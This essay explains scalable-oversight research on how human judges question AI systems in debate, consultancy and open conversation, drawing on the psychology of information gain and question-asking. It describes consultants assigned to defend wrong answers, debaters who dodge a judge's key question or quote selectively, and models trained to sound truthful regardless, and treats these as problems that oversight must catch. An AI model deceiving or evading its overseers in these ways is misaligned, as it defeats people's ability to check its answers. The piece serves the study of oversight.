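# How well people question AI systems when they oversee them

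## Judges who can question the AI they oversee

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce, during training and after release. Much of it relies on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare or score a model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards the outputs they preferred. In some forms of oversight, the person can also question an AI before reaching a verdict. Psychologists have long studied how well people ask questions, but AI researchers have rather little evidence on how well people question an AI or how much the answers help.

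An overseer's questions matter most when the overseer could not have produced the AI's answer, or even checked it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call this difficulty "expertise-limited verification" and count it among five bottlenecks in human supervision. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people giving feedback cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will teach a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem scalable oversight.

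In oversight experiments, the judge is the person (or sometimes a weaker AI model) who must decide whether an AI's answer is correct, and the answerer is whoever replies to the judge's questions. The judge is much like a car owner talking to a mechanic, who can't assess the gearbox but can ask to see the worn part.

### Debate, consultancy and open conversation

In a debate, two AIs argue fluently for opposing answers to the same question, and the judge, who knows that one answer is wrong, has to pick the right one. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this procedure in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie when an equally able opponent gains by refuting it.

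In a consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, must argue for an assigned answer whether or not it is right. Experimenters assign the wrong answer half of the time, so the judge starts from even odds. If the consultant omits or distorts a passage, only the judge can challenge it. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of training from human feedback, where a non-expert also faces one expert who may be unreliable.

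Open conversation is closest to the way people ordinarily use a chatbot. The assistant has no assigned side and chooses which answer to give. The judge asks whatever seems useful, then accepts or rejects the answer. No opponent argues against the assistant here either, and the judge doesn't know how often the assistant is wrong.

Debate and consultancy can each be static, where the judge reads a finished transcript and decides, or interactive, where the judge can ask questions or comment along the way. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran all four combinations with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Consultancy is by definition a dialogue, so for the static version they had a language model, GPT-4-Turbo, question the consultant and then gave the transcript to a human judge.

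Two 2026 studies still use static debates and give the judge of a debate no turn to speak. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), two AI debaters accuse different suspects in a detective story. The judges read the turns in order and can name a culprit only after marking every turn as read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also shows people completed debates, about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know.

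### Hard questions about a story the judge cannot read

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) calls for experiments on human judges and sets out what kind of task they need. The experimenter has to know the true answer, and the false one must still look plausible to the judge. The debaters must know more than the judge. A complete proof should be too long to fit into the debate, since otherwise one debater could write it out. The judge must also be able to check something. Irving and Askell's example of a hopeless case is a coin flip that both debaters have seen and the judge has not. One debater says heads, the other says tails, and no amount of argument will help the judge decide.

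The usual test bed, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), meets these conditions with stories. It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about long English texts, most of them science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Hired writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. For each question, five people then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to choose an answer. Another three or five people read without a time limit. A question went into the hard subset, which makes up about half of the collection, if most of the timed readers got it wrong and the untimed readers agreed on a correct answer.

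The unhurried readers also named the most tempting wrong option for each question. Oversight researchers keep that option and the correct answer, and drop the other two. Michael and colleagues used a question about why Pashkov, a character in a story about rival spies, sold small arms to the Cubans. The two options are that he wanted the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, or that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The events are fictional, so the judge can't rely on general knowledge and has to get the answer from experts who can read the story.

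In this arrangement, which researchers call information asymmetry, the experts have a source text that the judge lacks. The gap in knowledge is real and easy to control, but it is a limited substitute for a gap in ability. An advanced AI might reason better than its judge about a text both can read, and both Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues name this as a limit of their designs. Carro and colleagues hide no text. They use a strong model for the debaters and recruit judges without expertise in the topic, which is closer to the situation that worries researchers. These judges may already have beliefs about the topic, so the experimenters have to record those first.

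The story also gives judges something they can check. In Khan and colleagues' version, software compares every passage that a debater puts in quotation marks with the story and labels exact matches as verified quotes. Judges are told to trust no other quotes. Khan and colleagues note that without such a tool, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right. The label confirms only the wording of a passage, so the debater still decides where the quote starts and ends and which pages to leave out.

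### One question in two sessions

In an invented story, Varga commands a mining station on a frozen moon, and one night she switches off the landing beacon. The question is why she did it. Answer A is that she wanted to hide the station from a raiding ship. Answer B, the correct one, is that she needed the power for the pumps in the infirmary. The judge has not read the story and gives each answer a probability of 50%.

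In a static debate, the judge receives three finished rounds. Debater A has a verified quote in which the beacon goes dark and the raider passes without turning. Debater B has a verified quote in which two of the pumps have stopped and a third is failing. A replies that pumps fail on that station every week, and B replies that the raider's passing was luck. The last round repeats these arguments. The two quotes do not conflict. The judge wants to know whether Varga had heard of the raider when she reached for the switch. A has good reason to avoid that point, and B, who knows the story, has not noticed that the judge is missing it, so the judge has to decide without knowing.

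In an interactive debate, the judge can write after the first round, "When does Varga first learn about the raider? Please quote the passage." Answer A is wrong if Varga learned of it only afterwards and more likely if she knew beforehand, though B could still be right in that case. Debater B quotes a line in which the radio operator tells Varga the next morning what had gone by in the night. Debater A quotes a line saying that she had feared raiders since the spring. Both quotes are authentic, but the judge has to see that A's does not answer the question.

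If the judge asks the same question of a consultant who has to defend answer A, the consultant may mention only the line about the spring. The judge won't see the conversation with the radio operator unless they think to ask what happens the next morning.

Questions also have a cost, and Michael and colleagues built one into their rules. Their judges could continue for as many rounds as they liked, and ranked on a leaderboard by their average score:

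S = log₂(p) − 0.05 × t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge whose confidence is accurate can expect about −0.47 at 90% and about −0.40 at 92%, before the penalty for rounds. So even a question that only moves the judge from 90% to 92% raises the expected score by about 0.07, slightly more than the 0.05 penalty for another round. The judge should stop when the expected information gain of another round, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty from the replies, falls below the penalty. Khan and colleagues instead fixed the length at three rounds and let the judge make a statement after each, which both debaters could see.

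### What a judge's question might do

Judges can use questions to get evidence from the text that the experts have not quoted. In one debate about Pashkov, a judge who had seen only fragments of the arms sale scene asked a debater to quote all of it. In a consultancy on the same question, the judge asked for the first 500 characters of the story and then the last 500, so the consultant could not choose the passages. Michael and colleagues collected advice on questioning in regular feedback sessions with their participants. The participants thought that asking a consultant for evidence in favour of the other answer might not work, because a dishonest consultant can say that the story contains none. They suggested asking for evidence against the other answer instead. These tips come from the experience of practised judges, and nobody has tested them individually.

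Some of their advice is meant to expose contradictions. A judge can pick quotes and ask the consultant to explain them, which may be awkward for someone defending a false account. Or the judge can describe a scenario in which the opposite answer is true and ask the consultant to refute it. The consultant then has to look for specific evidence, which gives the judge more chances to spot a lie.

Other questions settle an ambiguity. The judge in the Pashkov debate asked whether the "fat little Russian" in a quote was Pashkov himself, because otherwise the quote proved little. Judges can also misunderstand the problem itself. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate between experts in theoretical computer science, in front of a lay judge who hardly intervened. The judge misunderstood the question and took the lying debater for the honest one. The honest debater didn't know what the judge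 was thinking, and so never corrected a mistake that would have been easy to fix. For the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

That episode also shows that it helps when the judge tells the experts what the main doubt is, whether in a comment or a question. Michael and colleagues first tried debates in which the judge stayed silent. Debaters could not tell whether they had dealt with a point, so they argued it again. Honest debaters stopped too soon because they overrated the strength of their case. Under the final rules, the judge therefore had a turn in every round, and both sides could see the judge's current probabilities.

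A question can also work for a reason that will not carry over to AI. Irving and Askell built a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people find it hard to lie fluently at speed. A machine may have no such trouble. This kind of concern is one reason to show judges completed transcripts, even though judges cannot question a transcript. Michael and colleagues let judges interact with the debaters but hid the timing of each reply by showing the latest speeches only when both were in. The precaution mattered because people played the experts in many of the sessions, and most of these people were members of New York University's debate team.

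### The question UK AISI asks

UK AISI poses three research questions in the agenda for the Alignment Project, a funding programme it launched in July 2025. The first is whether being able to query a strong model helps people tell whether its answers are accurate. The second is which queries work best, and the third is whether people tend to ask the questions that bring the most information relevant to the problem. For the third question, UK AISI refers researchers to psychological work on the quality of human questions.

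UK AISI says Irving and Askell's paper inspired its list of problems. Irving and Askell asked how skilled people are as judges by default, whether training improves them, whether their skill transfers between subjects and whether teams do better. Their paper presents the judge's own questions as a way to repair a debate that had gone wrong, while UK AISI treats those questions as a research topic.

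"Asking well" covers several skills, and a judge may have one without the others. The judge of the Varga debate had to come up with the question about timing with only a few quotes to go on. Recognising it as the best of five listed questions would have been a different and possibly easier task. Using the answer is another skill, since the judge has to see that the radio operator's line rules out answer A, that a fear dating from the spring does not change this, and how much to adjust the probabilities. A static debate requires only this kind of skill, which the judge applies to whatever the debaters chose to say. The same is true of Khan and colleagues' static consultancy, where a model had already asked the questions. In an interactive session, the judge must both come up with questions and use the answers, and the result also depends on the answerer. If the judge ends up with the wrong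 answer, the verdict alone does not show whether the judge never asked the right question, asked it and got an evasive reply, or misread a good one.

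## What makes a question diagnostic

The judge who asked when Varga first learned of the raider found a good question with very little information. Explaining why it was good, and how good, takes some probability theory. In the 1950s, statisticians began working out how to score questions to help plan experiments, and psychologists later used the same scores to study how people ask questions. A judge choosing between two answers faces nearly the simplest problem these researchers studied.

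A question is diagnostic if the likelihood of each reply depends on which hypothesis is true. In the Varga story, answer A is that Varga switched off the landing beacon to hide from the raider, and answer B is that she did it because she needed the power for the infirmary pumps. Experts who mislead make the problem harder, so suppose for now that the judge can ask yes-or-no questions of a neutral source who has read the story and answers honestly but sometimes gets a detail wrong.

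### How far a reply should move the judge

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the judge should assign to A after hearing a reply:

P(A | r) = P(r | A) × P(A) / [P(r | A) × P(A) + P(r | B) × P(B)]

Here r is the reply, and P(A) and P(B) are the judge's probabilities before asking. The upright bar means "given". So P(r | A) is the chance of hearing r if A is true, which statisticians call a likelihood, and P(A | r) is the probability of A once the judge has heard r. With two hypotheses, the rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

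P(A | r) / P(B | r) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(r | A) / P(r | B)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours A and a ratio below 1 favours B. If the ratio is exactly 1, even an interesting reply should not change the judge's probabilities.

The judge initially gives A and B a 50% chance each and is considering two questions. The timing question is whether Varga knew about the raider before she touched the switch. The judge expects a "yes" with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. (If A is true, she must have known, but the source could be mistaken.) The fear question is whether Varga was afraid of raiders. The judge expects a "yes" with probability 0.95 if A is true and 0.85 if B is true, since almost anyone in charge of a remote mining station would be afraid of them.

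| Question | Reply | Chance of this reply | Likelihood ratio, A to B | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Yes | 55% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Timing | No | 45% | 0.125 | 11% |
| Fear | Yes | 90% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Fear | No | 10% | 0.33 | 25% |

The fear question does little to separate answer A from answer B. The reply will almost certainly be "yes" if A is true, but it will also be "yes" with probability 0.85 if B is true, so the judge will probably hear "yes" and move only from 50% to 53%. The question still feels like a test of A, because it is about raiders and, if A is true, is even more likely than the timing question to get a "yes". A judge who thinks only about A might therefore prefer it. In the interactive debate, debater A took advantage of this by answering the judge's question about timing with a line about fear.

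People do overlook the likelihood of the evidence under the rival hypothesis. *Finding useful questions* (Nelson, 2005) describes a type of experiment in which participants weigh two hypotheses using two pieces of evidence, and may look up two of the four likelihoods. To form a likelihood ratio, they need the likelihood of the same piece of evidence under each hypothesis. Participants often choose another pair, from which they cannot work out a ratio.

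### Measuring uncertainty in bits

A likelihood ratio describes a reply, but the judge has to choose a question before knowing the reply. Several psychologists scored questions by averaging the likelihood ratios of the possible replies, always putting the larger likelihood on top, but Nelson shows that this can greatly overrate a question. A reply that rules out one hypothesis has an infinite ratio, so a question with even a small chance of such a reply gets an infinite score. Nelson recorded the gender and appearance of about 500 people walking across a university campus. None of the men wore a skirt, so "Is this person wearing a skirt?" gets an infinite score as a question for finding out someone's gender. Yet someone who asked it would guess correctly 52% of the time, compared with 93% for someone who asked about hair length.

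Expected information gain avoids this problem. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty that comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

In this formula p is the probability of A, log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, and H comes out in bits. A judge at 50% has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a judge who is certain has none. At 82% the entropy is 0.68 bits and at 11% it is 0.50. (With more than two hypotheses, each contributes a term of the same form, its probability times the logarithm of that probability, with a minus sign.) The expected information gain of a question Q is then

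EIG(Q) = H − Σ P(r) × H(r)

where H is the entropy before asking, P(r) is the chance of reply r, H(r) is the entropy after that reply, and Σ means adding up over all possible replies. For the timing question this is 1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50), or about 0.40 bits. For the fear question it is 1 − (0.90 × 0.998 + 0.10 × 0.81), or about 0.02 bits. The timing question is worth almost twenty times as much.

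The most informative reply to a judge's question may be one the judge is unlikely to hear. A "no" to the fear question would cut the judge's uncertainty by 0.19 bits, but it comes only one time in ten, and the usual "yes" cuts it by 0.002 bits. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2018), in *Do People Ask Good Questions?*, make the same point with lost car keys. If the keys are unlikely to be in the kitchen, asking whether they are there is a poor question, even though a "yes" would almost end the search.

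Suppose the keys are equally likely to be in any of eight rooms, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If you ask only whether they are in the kitchen, a "yes" removes all 3 bits and a "no" removes 0.19, for an average of 0.54. Asking whether they are in one of four named rooms removes exactly 1 bit whatever the reply. A judge who asks whether the text anywhere states Varga's motive outright is asking a question like the one about the kitchen. A "yes" would be very informative, but the answer is probably "no" for a story that people find hard to answer questions about.

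### Relevant, difficult, deep and persuasive

A question can be relevant without being diagnostic, like the fear question. Asking whether Varga visited the infirmary within the hour is diagnostic even though it has nothing to do with beacons or raiders, because a "yes" is a good deal more likely if she was worried about the pumps.

A question's difficulty doesn't indicate whether it is diagnostic either. A judge might test the source by asking how much power the beacon draws. A correct reply would show that the source has read the story closely, but the judge would learn nothing from it about why Varga switched the beacon off, unless that amount of power makes a difference to the pumps.

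Classifying questions by depth ignores what the asker knows, which is most of what matters for a judge. Rothe and colleagues describe work by Arthur Graesser and co-workers, who classed questions that ask why, how or what if as deep, and questions that ask who, what, when or where as shallow. The share of deep questions in a class correlated with students' exam scores. But as Rothe and colleagues point out, a deep question gives no information to a learner who already knows the answer. And "When does Varga first learn about the raider?" counts as shallow even if the judge doesn't know the answer.

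Persuasiveness is a property of replies more than of questions. An expert may describe the failing pumps so movingly that the judge is ready to decide for B. But if the expert could have defended a false answer just as movingly, the eloquence has a likelihood ratio of 1. The judge should count only what the expert would have been less likely to say if B were false.

### When two measures disagree

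Besides information gain, a question can be scored by its probability gain, which is the expected rise in the chance of a correct verdict, assuming the judge picks whichever answer is more probable after the reply. In the Varga story, a judge who asks nothing is right half the time. A judge who asks the timing question, then picks A after a "yes" and B after a "no", is right 85% of the time, so that question has a probability gain of 0.35. The fear question has a probability gain of 0.05.

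The two measures agree about those questions, but they can disagree about others. Nelson gave students a puzzle about a planet where two kinds of creature, gloms and fizos, are equally common. A visitor meets one and wants to know which kind it is. Thirty per cent of gloms drink tea, but only 0.01% of fizos do. Seventy per cent of gloms gurgle a lot, and so do 30% of fizos. Asking about tea has the higher information gain (0.17 bits against 0.12), but asking about gurgling has the higher probability gain (0.20 against 0.15).

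A visitor who asks about gurgling identifies the creature correctly 70% of the time, compared with 65% for a visitor who asks about tea. A creature that drinks tea is almost certainly a glom, but 85% of the time the creature doesn't drink tea, and the visitor's best guess is then right only 59% of the time. Neither answer about gurgling is conclusive, but the visitor's best guess is right 70% of the time after either one.

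The best question for a judge to ask depends on what the judge has to do afterwards. As Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) note in *Experience matters*, probability gain is by definition the best measure when all correct verdicts are equally good and all errors are equally bad. So a judge who can ask one question and then has to give one verdict should ask about gurgling. In Michael and colleagues' debates, however, the judges' score depended on the logarithm of their final probability. Leaving aside the penalty for extra rounds, the expected score of a judge whose confidence is accurate is then the negative of the entropy. A question's expected information gain is therefore exactly the expected increase in the score, so the tea question is better.

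Probability gain is also zero whenever no reply could change the verdict, which can look odd. Suppose other evidence has already made the judge 90% confident in A. A "yes" to the timing question would raise this to 98% and a "no" would lower it to 53%. The judge would choose A in both cases, so the question has no probability gain, although it still provides 0.16 bits of information on average. Jonathan Baron and co-workers found that people asked to rate medical tests gave positive ratings even to tests that could not change the best diagnosis, and called this information bias. Nelson replies that many of these tests have value if the aim is to reduce uncertainty. Whether valuing such a test is a mistake depends on whether the person asking will ever need more than a verdict.

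Rothe and colleagues use a third measure, expected savings, which is how much a question is expected to reduce the penalty for the asker's mistakes. They apply it to a version of Battleship in which players try to locate hidden ships on a grid and then colour in the tiles they haven't seen, earning a point for each correct tile. Asking how many tiles the ships cover has high information gain because every reply rules out many arrangements, but it has low expected savings because the number doesn't help much in deciding how to colour any particular tile.

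Expected savings and probability gain are equivalent when a judge gives one verdict and both kinds of error are equally harmful. They differ when one error is worse. If wrongly approving answer A does nine times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, the judge should approve A only when the probability that it is correct is above 90%. Starting from even odds, a "yes" to the timing question raises that probability to 82%. The judge would therefore reject A after either reply, so the question has zero expected savings even though it provides 0.40 bits of information.

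The question saves nothing if the judge can't ask another. But if an equally good question on a separate matter also got a "yes", the probability of A would rise to 95%, and the judge could approve A.

### Planning more than one question

With all of these measures, researchers usually score a question as if it were the last. A judge with several turns can do better by planning, because a question that is worthless alone may make the next one valuable.

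For example, suppose Varga's station has an alarm lamp. One colour warns of raiders and the other of trouble in the infirmary, but the crew swap the meanings at random to confuse spies. The judge knows that Varga acted on the lamp. Asking only which colour was lit gives 0 bits, because red and green are equally likely under both A and B. Asking only what red meant that night also gives 0 bits. Correct answers to both questions settle the case, so together they give 1 bit. A judge who looks only one step ahead will always ask the timing question first, because it gives 0.40 bits, and will never see a reason to ask about the lamp.

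Real judges ask questions like this. The judge in the Pashkov debate asked who the "fat little Russian" was. The judge could tell from the reply how much weight to give a quote, even though the reply alone could show little about Pashkov's motive.

In *Towards a theory of heuristic and optimal planning for sequential information search*, Nelson, Meder and Jones (2018) studied this problem with calculations and computer simulations. They found that in the puzzle about gloms and fizos, the best first question for reaching a correct verdict changes under a wide range of probabilities if the visitor may ask a second one. They found similar failures of one-step measures in a game where the player identifies a person by asking yes-or-no questions. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that finding the most efficient sequence of questions in this game is NP-complete, so nobody knows an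 efficient general method for doing it, even with a computer.

People don't seem to plan much either. *Stepwise versus globally optimal search in children and adults* reports two experiments with a guessing game in which players could find the best first question only by planning ahead. The players were 151 children, aged around 8 or around 10, and 101 adults. The children searched as efficiently as the adults, and both groups mostly considered what a question would achieve at the next step. The game had a fixed set of candidates and honest replies. Judges who also have to follow an argument between experts probably don't plan further ahead, though nobody seems to have checked.

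Planning also requires some idea of how the answers depend on each other. A judge who asks whether Varga knew about the raider, and then whether anyone had warned her of it, is largely asking the same thing twice. After one "yes", a second adds little evidence, so multiplying the two likelihood ratios would make the judge overconfident.

A judge also has to weigh a question's gain against the penalty for asking it. At Michael and colleagues' penalty of 0.05 per round, the timing question is well worth a round and the fear question is not. But a judge who stops as soon as the next question's gain falls below the penalty is again looking only one step ahead. That judge would never ask about the lamp, although two rounds would gain 1 bit for a total penalty of 0.10. Without a scoring rule, questions still take the judge's time and attention, and some may take more than others. A request to quote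 a whole scene takes much longer to deal with than a yes-or-no question.

### Judges who do not know the likelihoods

One objection is that the judge needs to know the likelihoods. Most people can guess how a frightened commander would behave, but questioning matters most when the judge lacks expertise, and such a judge may not know how likely a reply would be if the AI's answer were wrong.

Misjudging how diagnostic a question is can do more harm than choosing a weak question. Suppose a judge who can't read code has to decide whether a program works, and asks whether the program passes its tests. The judge assumes that a working program would pass with probability 0.9 and a faulty one with probability 0.2, but the tests are easy and the true figures are 0.95 and 0.85. On hearing "yes", the judge becomes 82% confident that the program works, when the evidence supports only 53%. Under the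 logarithmic scoring rule, a judge who asks nothing and stays at 50% scores −1, while a judge who asks this question and misreads the reply can expect about −1.27. The lower score is due entirely to misplaced confidence. If the score depended only on the verdict, the judge would lose nothing, since "yes" is still slightly more likely from a working program.

Experience can teach people the likelihoods, but slowly. In the main experiment of *Experience matters*, students sorted pictures of plankton into two species by features such as the eye and the claw, and learned after each picture whether they were right. Depending on the version of the task, the median student needed between 690 and 1,082 pictures to master the probabilities. When they could then look at only one feature, between 82% and 97% of them preferred the one with the higher probability gain. Nelson and colleagues then gave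 the same students the same probabilities as percentages in a different puzzle. Their choices were much less consistent and bore no detectable relation to their earlier ones. Someone overseeing an AI on hard questions will rarely see a thousand similar cases and learn the right answer after each one, and being told the right percentages may not be a substitute.

Rough guesses can still help a judge choose a question. When A and B are equally likely, the probability gain of a yes-or-no question is half the gap between its two likelihoods. So the judge only needs to estimate how likely a "yes" is if A is true and if B is true, then choose the question with the widest gap. Even guesses that are quite far off can rank questions correctly. A judge who put the likelihoods for the timing question at 0.7 and 0.4 would estimate its value at 0.07 bits instead of 0.40, but would still rank it above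 the fear question.

The judge can also ask about the likelihoods themselves, such as how often the pumps fail on Varga's station. The answer wouldn't by itself show why she switched off the beacon, but it would help the judge decide how much weight to give a quote in which the pumps are failing. In a debate, an opponent may volunteer this information. Debater A's reply that the pumps fail every week was a claim about a likelihood, because it meant the judge would probably have read about failing pumps even if answer A were true. A consultant defending B has no reason to mention it.

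Missing hypotheses are harder to deal with. In a debate or consultancy on two answers, the judge has a complete list of hypotheses. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) used a guessing game to train a language model to ask more informative questions. The model was also given a complete list, of eight candidates, at the start, and the researchers treated all eight as equally likely when they calculated information gain. They list both simplifications as limitations. In open conversation, an assistant's answer could be wrong in ways the judge has never thought of. The judge can add "something else" to the list of hypotheses, but can't easily say how likely any reply would be if "something else" were true.

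*Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2019) lists where hypotheses come from as one of nine open problems for this approach. It also notes that people often ask sensible questions with no hypotheses in mind, as when a visitor asks a local friend for a good place to eat. Expected information gain is therefore more useful to an experimenter than to the judge. The experimenter has read the story, can estimate how likely each reply was under each possible answer, and can score the judge's questions afterwards.

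## Choosing a good question and inventing one

When a game has fixed rules, a computer can calculate how useful any question about it is. Psychologists have used such games to compare people's questions with the best ones available. People were much better at picking a good question from a list than at thinking of one. None of these experiments involved overseeing an AI, so they can only suggest how well people would question one.

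### Writing questions about hidden ships

Rothe and colleagues used a six-by-six Battleship board that hides three ships, one blue, one red and one purple. Each ship is one tile wide and two to four tiles long, and lies horizontally or vertically. These rules allow about 1.6 million different boards.

In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online played five ordinary rounds and then typed one question about each of 18 boards with some tiles uncovered. Each question needed a short answer, such as a number, a colour, a coordinate or "yes", and participants could not join two questions with "and" or "or". "Where is the red ship?" broke the rules because one coordinate can't answer it, but "Where is one tile of the red ship?" was allowed. Participants earned 20 cents for every question that followed the rules, however good it was, and never heard the answers.

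To score the questions, the researchers translated each one by hand into a small program that computes its answer for any board. They could then run the program on every board that fits the uncovered tiles to find how likely each answer is and which boards it would rule out. Because the source in this game never makes a mistake, the questions with the highest expected information gain have many possible answers that are about equally likely. When no tiles are uncovered, asking whether the blue ship is three tiles long yields 0.92 bits on average, and asking for its length in tiles yields 1.58. Asking for the position of its top left tile yields about 5 bits, since the answer could be almost any tile on the grid.

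Participants typed 720 questions, and the researchers could score 605 of them. Nearly half were about the size of ships, and people most often asked "How many tiles is the [blue, red or purple] ship?" (185 times). Only 47 asked for the position of a ship's tile, although these were some of the most informative questions. On one board, four people asked for the top left part of the purple ship, a question the researchers had not thought of.

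Only 3% of the participants' questions were about something they could already work out from the board. When the researchers reassigned the questions to other boards at random, the average score fell, so people were fitting their questions to what they saw. Questions about the colour of a single tile, the only kind that ordinary Battleship allows, averaged 0.75 bits, and all the others averaged 1.26. But on all 18 boards, most questions were middling and the best ones were rare. The correlation between how often people asked a question and how much information it would provide was only 0.16.

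"Best" here means the best question that any participant typed, and a computer can find stranger ones. *Question Asking as Program Generation* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2017) used the same 605 questions to build a model that assembles questions from parts such as "size" and "colour". The paper notes that a model designed only to maximise information will produce a question such as the size of the red ship, plus ten times the size of the blue ship, plus a hundred times the size of the purple ship. The answer is a single number whose digits give all three sizes. To produce questions like those people ask, the model also had to give weight to simplicity. So people give up information partly to ask something another person can easily follow. That can't be the only reason, because asking for the top left tile of a ship is simple too.

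### Ranking questions that other people wrote

Rothe and colleagues then showed 45 new people the same 18 boards, each with six of the earlier questions, and asked them to rank the six from best to worst. The list for one board included "Is the red ship horizontal?", "Is the red ship 2 tiles long?" and the question about the top left part of the purple ship.

The average rankings were close to the computer's. Their correlation with expected information gain was 0.89, compared with −0.04 for the number of times people had come up with the same questions in the first experiment. In a third experiment, 41 people received the answer to their top-ranked question and then coloured in the rest of the board, with a chance to earn ten cents for each correct tile. The correlation between rankings and expected information gain was 0.87 in this experiment. In both ranking experiments, most participants'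 choices fitted expected savings better than information gain, which suggests they were thinking about how the answer would help them colour the tiles.

These correlations probably overstate how well individual people judge questions. They use ranks averaged over all participants, so one person's mistakes partly cancel out another's. The researchers also selected the six questions to differ as much as possible in quality and popularity. On the one board for which nobody had written a very good question, the scores were closer together and the rankings in the second experiment hardly matched them. A judge choosing between two questions of fairly similar quality might not do much better than chance.

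People can also adjust their rankings to a new goal. In a follow-up, *Asking goal-oriented questions and learning from answers*, Rothe, Lake and Gureckis (2019) gave 40 people specific goals for ranking questions. On one board, "Is the purple ship horizontal?" ranked first when the goal was to find each ship's orientation and near the bottom when it was to find each ship's size. The average correlation between people's rankings and information gain was 0.84.

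Taking account of earlier answers was harder. Another 40 people saw a board with one question and its answer, then ranked six possible follow-up questions. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.71 with information gain, but a score that ignored the earlier answer did nearly as well, at 0.60. When participants were analysed individually, the score that used the earlier answer fit better for only 21 of the 40. Judges who question an AI over several rounds need to take account of earlier answers every time, or they will use rounds to ask about things they could already have worked out.

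### Why a good question may never come to mind

Rothe and colleagues doubt that a lack of effort explains why people wrote poor questions, because the people who ranked questions in the second experiment had much the same incentives and did well. They also doubt that participants were unsure what they could ask, since the instructions were simple and reminders of the permitted answers kept appearing. In response to the idea that people only needed to see a good example, they invite readers to look through the lists of questions and think of a better one, which is surprisingly difficult.

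They suggest that people search for a question and stop once they find a good enough one. The number of possible questions is practically unlimited, so nobody can consider them all. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024) turns a similar idea into a computer model, which draws a few candidate questions and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain.

Someone could be an excellent judge of questions and still ask mediocre ones. Suppose one in twenty of the questions that occur to a player is very good, and the player always recognises a very good question. A player who thinks of three questions will have a very good one to ask only 14% of the time, compared with 64% for a player who thinks of twenty. Such a player would benefit from thinking of more questions, but not from better judgement.

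This explanation fits the results, but Rothe and colleagues recorded only the question each participant finally typed, so they don't know how many others the participant considered or whether any were better.

### Smaller games, where adults do well

Adults can invent very good questions when there isn't much to search through. In *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search*, Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues (2016) had children and 23 university students play a version of twenty questions. In one round, players saw pictures of eight animals and eight plants. The animals were four fish and four birds (two owls and two parrots). Players had to find out which category of things lived on an imaginary planet. There were 14 possible solutions, some as broad as "animals" and others as narrow as "owls". Players asked their own questions, and the experimenter replied "yes",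 "no" or "some".

The best opening question is about all the animals or all the plants, which yields 1.29 bits. Asking about birds yields 1.16 bits, and asking about owls yields 0.75. The students usually started with one of the broadest categories, and their opening questions averaged about 1.23 bits, very close to the maximum.

They did less well over the whole game. The students needed 3.36 questions on average, while a computer that always asked the most informative question needed 2.85. Part of the difference came from students not knowing when to stop. Twelve of the 23 students kept asking questions in at least one round after the answers had ruled out every solution but one. In a second study, where players could test only one pictured object at a time, 22 other students needed 4.11 tests on average and the computer needed 4.17.

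The students in this game may have asked such good questions mainly because they had a short list of possible questions more or less in front of them. Every useful question named a category they could see in the pictures, and the experimenter refused to answer questions that cut across the categories, such as whether the object had something brown. A Battleship player has to invent questions, such as whether two ships touch or where the top left corner of a ship is. This game also has far fewer possible solutions than Battleship, but that may matter less, since people ranked Battleship questions well even with up to 1.6 million possible boards.

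Once the students in Nelson and colleagues' study knew the two species of plankton, they only had to choose which of two features to look at, so they didn't need to invent a question. The median student chose the feature with the higher probability gain in 100 of 101 trials.

In one version, 70% of the plankton belong to species A. One feature, say a dark claw, appears in 29% of species B and never in species A. Another, say a yellow eye, appears in 57% of species A and never in species B. Checking the claw is useful because a dark one changes the verdict from A to B. Checking the eye can't change the verdict, because a yellow eye proves that the plankton is an A and a black eye still leaves A very slightly more likely. Of the students who had learned from pictures, 82% preferred the feature that could change their verdict. Only 30% did among those who had read the probabilities as percentages.

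So people don't always recognise the better of two questions, even when they have all the relevant numbers. Battleship players didn't have percentages or hundreds of examples to learn from, but they could picture the possible boards and see which ones an answer would rule out. An overseer who wants to know whether an AI's program works may have no similar set of possibilities to picture.

### Asking your own questions or seeing someone else's

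A judge who reads a finished consultancy sees questions that somebody else chose. This shouldn't matter much if a good question is as useful to a reader as to the person who asked it. Psychologists have tested this idea with "yoked" learners, who each see exactly the evidence that another person selected.

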